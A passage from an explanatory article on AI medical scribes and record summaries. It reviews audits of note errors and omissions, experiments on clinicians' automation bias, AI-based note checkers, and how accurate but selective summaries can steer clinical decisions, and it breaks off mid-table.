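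A fairer objection is that none of the products had a patient record to work from. In many clinics, software linked to the record would already have the patient's name and sex and the appointment date. When the team stopped counting invented identities and dates as failures, the share of all notes with a failure fell to 24.8%. That figure still doesn't estimate how a linked scribe would perform, because the record might also prevent other errors, such as by showing an allergy that the microphone missed, and might cause new ones when it disagreed with what the patient said.

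Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing what the AI models had decided. One, a doctor and an author of the paper, upheld 20 of 21 verified errors. The other, who had no part in the study, upheld all 12 they reviewed. The samples also included 13 candidate errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. In one, a clinician had explained the warning signs of meningitis, including a rash that does not fade under pressure, and the note read as though the patient had such a rash, when in fact the patient's rash did fade.

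On this evidence, the figure of one in three is probably too low. But the clinicians dismissed only one of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever the software flagged. The authors also work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, which gives them an interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. They have published their instructions and all 618 findings, but not the notes, because the products' terms restrict sharing them.

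### The same errors under two sets of instructions

The reviewer's instructions affected the count more than anything else Fox and colleagues tested. They drew 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 candidate errors, and gave them again to one of the two models that had tried to refute those errors. The evidence was the same, but under the new, more lenient instructions the model had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the passage corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

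This model upheld 9.3% of the candidate errors under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%, so the apparent error rate of the same software depended heavily on which instructions the model was given.

Reviewers could disagree about the faithful note from the knee consultation, which includes the scribe's own wording, "on exertion". A strict reviewer would probably reject a complaint about this phrase, because climbing stairs is exertion and the inference is defensible. A lenient reviewer might ask for the patient's own words. Reviewers could also disagree if the note had put "no swelling" under Subjective. In the experiment, the strict reviewers upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, and the lenient one upheld 88.5%.

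Neither percentage is the true error rate. The strict standard is the better guide to whether a note could mislead the next doctor, since it leaves out most quibbles about style and layout. But it also excluded the false meningitis sign, so it missed at least some errors that could be dangerous. The results also depended on which model checked the notes. Given the same strict instructions, the other company's model found errors in 54.8% of the sampled notes.

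A vendor's error rate also depends on what it counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a company's research team that reduced the share of its notes flagged for invented content from 35.2% to 9.1%, simply by counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported. A hospital given only the second figure would learn little about the product. NHS England requires buyers to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but sets no standard method for calculating it.

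### Why the audits disagree about omissions

Other audits agree that drafts contain errors, but their figures are hard to compare.

| Audit | Notes examined | Who judged them | Overall result | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565 from three products | AI models, with clinicians checking samples | 31.3% of notes had a verified failure | 23.1% of errors |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 from two products | The trainee doctors who had read the doctor's part | 70% of notes had an error | 83% of errors for one product, 54% for the other |
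| Asgari and colleagues | 450 written by GPT-4 | Two doctors for each note, then a senior clinician | 1.47% of note sentences had invented content | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 from real visits | The doctor who saw the patient | 5.3% of notes had a potentially serious error | 18% of notes |

Biro and colleagues turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a trainee doctor read the doctor's while an AI scribe drafted the note, which the trainee then checked for errors. The trainees found 127 errors, nearly three per note. A senior doctor had edited the scripts for clarity, so the speech was cleaner than it would be in most clinics.

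Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for Tortus, tried 18 ways of instructing GPT-4, a model from 2023, and had 50 doctors check the resulting notes sentence by sentence. The doctors found about one invented sentence for every two or three notes. This looks small as a rate per sentence, 1.47%, because notes averaged 29 sentences. The doctors also found nearly four omitted sentences per note. Omissions made up 90% of all the errors in the study, a higher share than in any of the other audits, although the published omission rate of 3.45% sounds like the lowest.

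Part of the disagreement therefore comes from using different denominators. When Fox and colleagues counted notes instead of errors, they found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the pilot that Taylor and colleagues describe. The two teams used such different methods that the similarity may be partly coincidental.

Omission rates also differ between products. The same trainees judged both scribes that Biro and colleagues tested, and found 2.5 omissions per note for one and 1.5 for the other. The scribe with fewer omissions also produced far more irrelevant or misplaced text, which further lowered its omission share. Adding irrelevant text could therefore lower a product's omission share even if its notes included no more of the patient's symptoms.

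The remaining difference comes from what counts as an omission. A reviewer can show that a dose is wrong by comparing two numbers, but showing that something is missing requires deciding that it belonged in the note, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Taylor and colleagues asked doctors whether the draft left out anything they would have included themselves, so the standard depended on each doctor's habits. Fox and colleagues used AI models instructed to reject anything debatable. The models upheld 24.6% of candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. If they had upheld both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest class of error.

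The models also accepted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. In a sample of 40 omissions that they rejected, this was the reason for 10. But a doctor who checks only the allergy list may miss an allergy mentioned in the history. The physician author reviewed ten of the rejected omissions, judged that eight should not have counted, and abstained on two, but saw only part of the note for most of the ten.

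AI reviewers may be poor at noticing omissions. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues describe, AI models could usually tell a clean note from one with added or altered content, but they did little better than chance when the other note was missing a fact. The team's discovery step used an AI model to look for omissions, so its count of them is likely to be low. This weakness also undermines the high scores for thoroughness that an AI model gave the notes in the Wisconsin trial.

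Most of this evidence supports the critics' claim that summarising involves judgment about relevance. If omission were purely clerical, reviewers who read the same conversation should agree on what was missing. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were real, and they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. But that study covered errors of all kinds, so it does not show that omissions are the main source of disagreement.

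### How many errors could affect care

The pilot by Taylor and colleagues gives the most useful estimate of serious errors, because it covers real patients and the doctors who judged the notes had been in the room. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for two months in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of their own drafts. They gave about a third of the drafts less than full marks. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. These errors included a wrong dose in the plan and an invented instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

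The doctors produced 7,545 notes with the scribe during the pilot. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of these notes contained a potentially serious error. The rated drafts may not have been typical, because the doctors were volunteers and most rated fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for. The doctors also usually rated a draft about four hours after the visit, so they would have missed the omission of any symptom they had forgotten by then.

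Asgari and colleagues found that 44% of invented sentences were major errors, compared with 16.7% of omitted ones, and concluded that inventions are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of any single error, but omissions were so much more common that the doctors found 286 major omissions and only 84 major inventions. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, the part of the history that a diagnosis most depends on. Major inventions appeared most often in the plan, where other clinicians look for instructions.

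Fox and colleagues graded 617 findings and rated 476 of them critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change clinical action or safety. This three-quarters share does not apply to all scribe errors, because earlier steps had already removed most of the trivial ones. The line between cosmetic and clinical errors can also be uncertain. The models that checked the invented dates rated only 2 of 44 as highly important, but 12 of the 44 were rated critical in a separate grading against a clinical scale.

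Overall ratings can hide omissions, because a note can be good in general and still leave out an important symptom. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six products for primary care. All six omitted something, yet the evaluators rated the notes from every product as good or excellent.

### Notes that clinicians write themselves

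Clinicians' own notes also omit things and contain mistakes, so none of these figures shows that scribes make the record worse. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026) points out that existing documentation in intensive care is prone to error, particularly omissions. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes on the same consultations, so they cannot say whether a doctor would have done better.

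Some errors in a clinical note come from the conversation it records. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe included 11 of them in its notes and the other included 12. Ten of the errors were in interpreting the patient's words, and one scribe repeated 8 of these while the other repeated all 10. A doctor who did not speak the patient's language would probably have written down the same mistakes.

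In the largest direct comparison, Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration recorded five simulated primary care visits. They asked 11 AI scribes and a group of doctors, pharmacists and nurses to write notes from the recordings. Raters who did not know which notes came from AI scored the human notes higher in every case, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The trade publication Federal Practitioner reports that the gap was especially wide for a patient with acute low back pain, for whom the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3.

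This comparison has some limits. The clinicians did not write their notes in a real clinic, where the next patient might have been waiting. Background noise and face masks widened the gap in two of the visits, and the averages may hide a good product among the eleven. The scale measures organisation and brevity as well as accuracy, and its ratings have been inconsistent. In an earlier study of emergency department notes that Fox and colleagues cite, two sets of ratings of the same notes barely correlated. Still, unreliable ratings are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 23 points, or a gap in the same direction in all five cases.

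Other comparisons are more favorable to the software. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians' notes contained an average of one error and four omissions. One of their best set-ups produced 3 inventions and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about two omissions per note, none of them major. They conclude that well-designed software can make fewer errors than people. But different reviewers counted the human errors. The team also repeatedly revised its instructions to the model while testing them on the same consultations, which makes the best result look better than it would on new consultations.

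The team also asked some of its own clinicians to write notes from the transcripts, and checked them in the same way as the AI notes. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more invented content but fewer omissions. However, in another vendor's comparison, which Fox and colleagues discuss, reviewers found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes on the same visits. It is therefore unclear which kind of note contains more invented content. The evidence that AI notes omit more is somewhat better, since even a company that sells a scribe found this.

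Even with equal numbers of errors, the two kinds of note would not be equivalent. A doctor who leaves chest tightness out of a note has usually heard it and decided it did not matter, or will remember it if the patient comes back. When an AI scribe leaves it out, there may have been no such decision by anyone. The product that dropped spoken diagnoses did so in 22 of the consultations Fox and colleagues used, which looks more like a flaw in its note format than a series of decisions about what mattered.

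Nearly all of this research concerns drafts, not the signed notes that doctors later read. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow in Oregon who led an audit of five AI scribes, made this point about the Veterans Health Administration study to Federal Practitioner. Her audit found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, but neither study examined the notes after clinicians had edited them.

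## Whether clinicians catch the errors in drafts

A wrong dose in a draft does no harm if the doctor corrects it before signing, and the administrative view assumes that doctors do. *From authoring to editing*, a framework for training junior doctors to use scribes, divides this assumption into two parts, that reviewers are good enough to find the errors and that they actually review the drafts. It argues that published studies of scribes address neither part, because they have mostly measured time and workload. Some indirect evidence comes from one group of researchers who compared drafts with the notes that clinicians signed, and from others who planted errors in AI output to see who noticed.

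### Why a fluent draft is hard to check

Some errors are so absurd or out of place that even a doctor skimming the draft will probably notice them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic where a scribe working in Dutch turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", which means plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. The clinic's doctors also caught a line advising a patient to continue chemotherapy, which a cardiologist would not normally advise.

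When the scribe leaves out the chest tightness that a patient mentioned during a knee consultation, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. To find the gap, the clinician has to compare the draft with her memory of the consultation, which is a different task from proofreading.

The doctor's memory of the consultation also fades during the day. Straight afterwards, she can probably still remember what the patient said about the stairs. By the evening she has seen twenty other people, and the draft may be the clearest account she has left. If she leaves her notes until then, she is checking the draft against a memory that reading the draft helps to refresh.

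Careful checking also uses up time that the scribe was supposed to save. *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes in dentistry and wider health care, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Doctors in the UCLA trial spent about that long on an entire note before they had a scribe. The tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that thorough editing cancels the saving, but it suggests that little of the saved time would remain. Clinicians have even less time to check drafts if their clinic has already filled the saved minutes with extra appointments.

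Doctors may also check less as a tool improves, a worry the AI Airlock delegates raised. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI output more when it is harder to verify. If this applies to notes, doctors will defer most on omissions, where they most need to be suspicious. Fluent prose may add to the problem by sounding more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

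### What clinicians change

For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians in early 2026 who used Abridge's scribe in outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine. Most had used it for more than 50 visits. They described catching some serious errors. One draft gave a patient their spouse's transplant history. Another included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy orders, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about them. Clinicians also said that when a patient's story changed, a draft might keep the first version unless they restated the later one. The naproxen error in the knee consultation was similar.

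Several clinicians also added patients' denials of symptoms, which the scribe had left out even though the clinician had asked about them. So at least some clinicians notice omissions, particularly when the missing fact is one they always record.

However, clinicians mentioned other reasons for editing more often than accuracy. Of the 30 clinicians, 26 talked about making notes more professional and easier to review, 25 about legal, billing and evidence requirements, and 17 about protecting the accuracy of the record. These counts show only what came up in an interview, not how many edits each reason produced. But they suggest that a heavily edited note may not have been well checked. A doctor can cut three paragraphs to one and replace "black stool" with "melena" without asking what is missing. The interviews also cover only errors that clinicians noticed, and two of the interviewees were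 co-authors of the paper.

Some clinicians complained that the drafts overstated their certainty. One told Guo and colleagues that the software turns a spoken "possibly this" into a definite statement. Another found that the draft recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it.

Dropping the word "possible" from "possible angina" changes the diagnosis, even if the draft describes the symptoms accurately. A doctor who reads "possible angina" knows that the cause is still unconfirmed. She will look for the ECG result, perhaps order more tests, and keep other causes of a tight chest in mind, such as asthma or acid reflux. If she reads only "angina", she will think the diagnosis has been confirmed, and may start treatment, skip the tests, and attribute any new breathlessness to angina. A coder can also enter angina as an established condition,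 and it will then appear in searches of the record.

The same research group looked for this problem in a much larger set of notes. In *Examine Clinicians’ Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts from two companies' scribes with the final versions, using a list of 536 words and phrases that affect certainty. They concentrated on sentences that clinicians had reworded. In 4,803 sections, the reworded text contained a hedge where the draft had none, and in 3,135 the clinician had removed every hedge. Overall, clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381.

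This is weaker evidence than it seems for the complaint that drafts are too definite, because the clinicians' replacement text was also longer. In sections with at least one hedge, it averaged 19.8 words, compared with 12.75 in the draft. That works out to about 5.5 hedges per hundred words before editing and 5.3 after, so clinicians may have just written more of everything. The list of hedges also includes "or" and "if", and some of the most common swaps were between those two words.

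The specific substitutions are more persuasive. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times and to "possible" 20 times, and neither reverse change was among the ten most common. But these are few edits in a very large set. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare the notes with recordings, so they could not tell whether a clinician was restoring a doubt voiced in the consultation or adding one for legal protection. Some of the clinicians interviewed were open about adding doubt for legal protection, writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out. The comparison also does not show how many overconfident statements clinicians left unedited.

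Clinicians make the same mistake in their own notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used AI models to audit 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript. Most of the differences in the larger collection were missing facts, but the audit also found tentative statements recorded as definite, such as a diagnosis that the clinician had given as "I think you've got a little contusion".

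Adding hedges throughout a draft does not make it safe. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) inserted AI-written content into old hospital records and found that later AI summaries included tentative diagnoses that nothing in the record supported.

### Experiments with planted errors

Comparing drafts with final notes can't reveal how many errors clinicians missed, because nobody knows how many the drafts contained. Researchers can count the misses if they plant the errors themselves. The experiment closest to reviewing a scribe's draft involved replies to patients' online messages. Biro, who also led the scripted comparison of two scribes, ran it with colleagues in 2025, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gives the main results. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each handled 18 messages,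 all with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed them before the replies were "sent".

On average, doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor fixed them all. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, catching between a quarter and a third of each. This is surprising if omissions are much harder to see, but four drafts are too few to show whether they are.

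Doctors seem warier of drafted replies in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilots used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them before sending. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics, which found that the drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the editing work. Low use limits the harm from bad drafts. But as with notes, a doctor may rewrite a reply to make it sound kinder without checking clinical details such as the dose.

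Other experiments have tested explicit advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

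Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The training evidently did not fully protect doctors from flawed advice. However, both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether doctors do worse with flawed advice than with none.

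*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger American experiment with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician worked through three cases alone and then six with an AI model that predicted pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. On the decisions where the model tended to be wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. The model produced scores instead of prose, but the loss in accuracy was similar in size to the one in Pakistan.

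People may also follow advice that they do not believe. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a study in which 68 people, mostly nurses, each read 21 short cases with an AI recommendation. Slightly more than half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants reported less trust in the wrong ones but still accepted half of them (374 of 748), even though they found out after each case whether the software had been right. They came from a paid online panel and the researchers did not verify their qualifications, so the exact rate means little for a GP surgery. But a doctor may similarly feel slightly uneasy about a draft and sign it anyway because she can't say what is wrong with it.

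Estimates of automation bias vary widely between studies. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. By contrast, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found an automation bias rate of only 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images. They cite earlier studies with rates between 6% and 11%.

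Part of the difference comes from what each team counted. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which an expert first gave a correct answer alone and then abandoned it for the software's wrong one. An expert who was wrong both times did not count, even if the software had discouraged a second look. Experts made half of their estimates under time pressure, which did not make them give in to wrong advice more often. But they relied more on the software when hurried, and when they did go wrong, their errors were larger.

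### When AI text helped or made little difference

Doctors' willingness to follow AI can also benefit patients. In the Stanford study *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American doctors watched a video of an actor playing a patient whose problem resembled that of the man with the sore knee. The patient had felt oddly tired and short of breath after a walk, recovered within minutes, and did not think it was serious. The doctors answered four questions about the case and could change their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4 or asking it their own questions. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a White man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

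Only 12% of the doctors had initially chosen to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Goh and colleagues planted no errors in the advice, so the trial shows that doctors will accept good advice but did not test whether they can recognise bad advice. When the researchers repeated the same prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department. This advice would have confirmed the mistake that most of the doctors made in their first answers.

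The most direct evidence about scribes comes from medical students. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked first-year students at Yale to write up an examination with an actor playing the patient. After submitting their own notes, 47 students received an AI scribe's note of the same encounter and wrote a final version using both. Raters who did not know which version they were reading gave the original and final notes similar marks, including for the assessment and plan. More than half of the students said the AI note had left out important details. They seem to have read it critically and taken little from it.

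The one exception was the chief complaint, the opening line on why the patient has come, where average marks fell from 69 to 60 out of 100, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Only 8 of the 47 AI notes included the symptom's duration in that line, and Talwalkar and colleagues think students probably lost marks by copying the shorter wording. If so, the students copied the AI draft's omission even though they had already recorded how long the symptom had lasted.

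The students also worked in the opposite order from a doctor with a scribe. The researchers had them write their own account of the patient before seeing the software's version, to protect their independent judgment. The study is good evidence for writing first and consulting the AI afterwards, but a clinic that did this would save no time.

The most encouraging evidence for clinician review comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced this way from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition mostly gets words wrong, and a reader can find a wrong word on the page. A language model that summarises can leave out a whole subject, which is harder to notice.

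### What carries over from advice to drafts

Most experiments on automation bias ask clinicians to respond to explicit recommendations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. Reviewing a scribe's draft differs from both, in some ways that may make errors easier to catch and in others that may make them harder to catch.

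The doctor reviewing a draft was in the room and usually has her own view of the patient before any text appears. This gives her a large advantage over the doctors in Pakistan, who knew only what was in the written case. If a draft says the man with the sore knee has gout, his GP will object immediately, because she has just told him it is wear and tear. So the rates at which doctors accept wrong diagnoses from a chatbot probably overstate how often they would accept one in a note.

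A clinician reviewing a draft is at a disadvantage because the draft doesn't look like advice. She knows she is supposed to agree or disagree with a statement like "the most likely diagnosis is pneumonia", but a tidy history under her own name seems to need only her signature. The participants in the experiments also had a case to solve and nothing else to do, whereas a doctor reviewing notes has usually finished thinking about the patient. The message experiment comes closest to this situation, since the doctors there were clearing a queue of drafts, and they missed most of the errors.

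Haste and familiarity probably affect both tasks. The experiments are also a fairly direct guide to how the next doctor will respond to the signed note, because she never met the patient and reads the note much as the doctors in the trials read their written cases. She has less reason to be suspicious than they did, because she assumes a colleague wrote it.

### Twenty notes a day

Suppose a GP writes 20 notes a day with a scribe, and 31.3% of the drafts contain a failure, the share that Fox and colleagues verified in their comparison of three products. She would then have about six faulty drafts a day. The table shows how many she would sign uncorrected, depending on how many she catches. The working conditions are hypothetical.

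| Faulty drafts she corrects | Faulty notes signed per day | Per five-day week | Share of all signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 4.2 | 21 | 20.9% |
| Two thirds | 2.1 | 10 | 10.4% |
| Nine tenths | 0.6 | 3 | 3.1% |

The first row uses roughly the catch rate from the experiment with patient messages, the last uses a rate close to the result for speech recognition, and the middle row is a point between them. Nobody has established which catch rate best describes a doctor with a scribe, and a doctor's rate probably varies over the day.

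Many of these faults would do no harm. In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of drafts contained potentially serious errors, which is probably an underestimate. At that rate, the same GP would receive about one such draft a day. She would sign three or four a week uncorrected if she caught a third of them, and about one a fortnight if she caught nine tenths.

The calculation treats a note as either fixed or not, but some drafts have several errors, and a doctor may correct the spelling of a drug while missing an error about an allergy. It also assumes that doctors catch serious and trivial errors equally often. They probably catch an absurd dose more often because it stands out, but a missing symptom is easy to overlook however serious it is.

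### Aids to checking

Software could take on some of this burden by linking each sentence in the draft to the transcript passage it is based on. These links should make invented content quicker to check, because a sentence about an examination that never took place will have no matching passage. They should also help with a wrong dose, provided the transcript has the dose right. But they cannot lead the GP to the chest tightness that the draft left out, because the draft has no sentence about it to link from.

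None of the experiments above tested links to the transcript. The nearest evidence concerns software that explains its recommendations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A link to the transcript could work better because it gives the doctor evidence instead of more explanation from the same software, but it could also reassure a doctor who never clicks on it.

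Doctors could also be required to supply or confirm the important parts themselves, as Ursin and Salloch suggest for the assessment. The Yale study somewhat supports this idea, because students who had written their own notes first were hard to sway. In a related test by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the clinicians used software that hid predictions likely to be wrong and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician.

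Withholding the software's prediction for some patients recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed it, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. They had all ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction could have been either positive or negative, yet some seem to have taken it to mean that nothing was wrong. A scribe that leaves the assessment blank, or asks for confirmation of only some items, could similarly lead clinicians to assume that whatever it leaves out is fine. Designers would need to test how clinicians interpret these omissions as well as the text.

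A third aid is a second AI model that checks the draft against the transcript and flags problems before the doctor sees them. Such checkers are poor at detecting omissions, a weakness that probably lowered Fox and colleagues' own count of omissions. The team tested checkers on pairs of notes that differed by one planted error (293 omissions and 202 additions or alterations) and recorded how often the faulty note got the lower score. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the rate was 79% to 94% when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

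Clinics have no error-free version of a note to compare with, so the team also tested the checkers on single notes. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of error-free notes, which is hardly better than chance. Two designs that gave yes-or-no verdicts and were told to look for missing facts flagged more than 40% of the faulty notes, but they also flagged about a third of the good ones, so a doctor would soon learn to ignore them. The researchers' own company uses a checker that is told omissions are not errors. When the researchers replaced that line with an instruction to report omissions, the checker still caught only about a quarter of them.

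According to Fox and colleagues, the difference arises because the model can compare an invented sentence with the transcript, but an omission leaves no sentence to compare. They therefore had the software first list the facts that the transcript establishes, then check whether each one is in the note, instead of checking in general for anything missing. For the knee consultation, it would list "chest tightness on stairs" and look for it in the note.

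An automated checker for missing facts helped, but not enough to replace a human reader. One version caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. It also named the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. A cheaper version, at about 5 cents a note, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both failed when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when a finding was missing from the examination but mentioned in the assessment. A checker built to find missing facts may also be poor at finding invented ones. In a test of only ten notes with fabrications, one version usually scored the fabricated note above the clean one, perhaps because it rewards notes with more content. A clinic would therefore need separate checkers for omissions and fabrications.

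For the GP with 20 notes a day, the gain would be modest. If about three of her drafts have an omission, as in the comparison of three products, the cheaper checker would correctly flag one of them and wrongly flag one complete note. Two interruptions a day would be tolerable. However, the settings that worked on the test notes did not transfer directly to notes from real products, so a clinic would have to adjust the checker to its own scribe.

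The checker's benefit also depends on the clinician continuing to read the drafts. If she catches a third of omissions herself and the checker independently catches 36.9%, together they find about 58%. If she stops looking because she trusts the checker, the total falls to 36.9%, only slightly more than she would catch alone.

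## Whether summaries of past records steer the next decision

A clinician who reads a record summary may never have met the patient, unlike one who signs a draft note. She uses the summary to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and nobody has to sign it. If the summary omits a fact, it is probably still in the record, but she would have to read the record itself to find it.

Doctors want these summaries because records have become long. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that notes grew 60% longer over a decade and that doctors spend more than five minutes reviewing each patient's chart. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) found that British GPs took a median of seven minutes to read a simulated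 record of only ten consultations, compared with the ten minutes a standard appointment lasts.

Tools that summarise past records are harder to describe as paperwork. The University of Pennsylvania's *Chart Hero* summarises the record in one view, and its makers built it because clinicians spend so long piecing together information "to inform decision-making about a patient's care". Some tools also leave no trace in the record. Heymann (2026), a technology executive who writes about the digital health market, reports that OpenAI's tool for Epic records reads the chart but writes nothing back to it. A colleague who later wondered why a doctor had not ordered a scan would find the original notes there, but not the summary the doctor had read.

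### One record, two true summaries

This example is constructed. A woman of 71 comes to an emergency department after two days of breathlessness. Her long record includes these entries:

- Heart failure since 2021, treated with furosemide, a drug that clears excess fluid. Two admissions for it in the past year. Stable at her last clinic visit.
- A blood clot in a leg vein in 2014.
- A letter from 2022 that mentions possible COPD, a chronic lung disease. Normal breathing tests in 2023.
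- A right knee replacement three weeks ago.
- A call to her GP last week about a sore right calf.

| | Summary that opens with heart failure | Summary that opens with surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Known heart failure, on furosemide, with two admissions for it in the past year. Possible COPD noted in 2022. Recent knee replacement. | Right knee replacement three weeks ago. Reported a sore right calf last week. Clot in a leg vein in 2014. Also has heart failure, stable at last clinic visit. |
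| Likely next step | A blood test for worsening heart failure, and more furosemide | Tests for a blood clot in the lung |

Every statement in both summaries is true. The one that opens with heart failure omits the sore calf and the old clot, which together with recent surgery are good reasons to suspect a clot in the lung. The word "known" adds no fact, but it makes heart failure sound like the settled explanation. The summary also repeats the old suspicion of COPD but leaves out the normal test results that followed.

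The summary that opens with surgery could also mislead. If the woman's heart is failing again, a doctor preoccupied with clots may send her for a scan and delay the treatment she needs. In either case the doctor will also talk to and examine her, and may well notice the fresh scar on her knee. The example shows that an accurate summary can still steer a doctor, but not how often a doctor would be misled.

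### Order, wording and old suspicions

Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan warned in *JAMA* in January 2024 that differences in the length, organisation and tone of AI summaries "could all nudge clinician interpretations and subsequent decisions" (quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, 2024). EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes Goodman's tests of ChatGPT-4, which produced summaries listing different conditions from the same instructions and documents. Its summaries of a patient's earlier admissions also changed depending on whether the request mentioned a possible heart attack or possible pneumonia. In one case the model wrongly added "fever" to a report of chills and a dry cough, which could tip a doctor towards diagnosing pneumonia.

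Goodman used a small sample of documents and did not test what doctors would do with the summaries. She and her colleagues wanted the tools to meet standards beyond accuracy and to be tested in clinical trials before becoming widely available. The tools are now common, but such trials are still scarce.

The best evidence that a true label can change what doctors do comes from text that nurses wrote. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 visits to American veterans' emergency departments by people with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Before the doctor saw each patient, a triage nurse typed a brief reason for the visit. The nurse mentioned heart failure in only 4.1% of visits.

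| Result after adjustment | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
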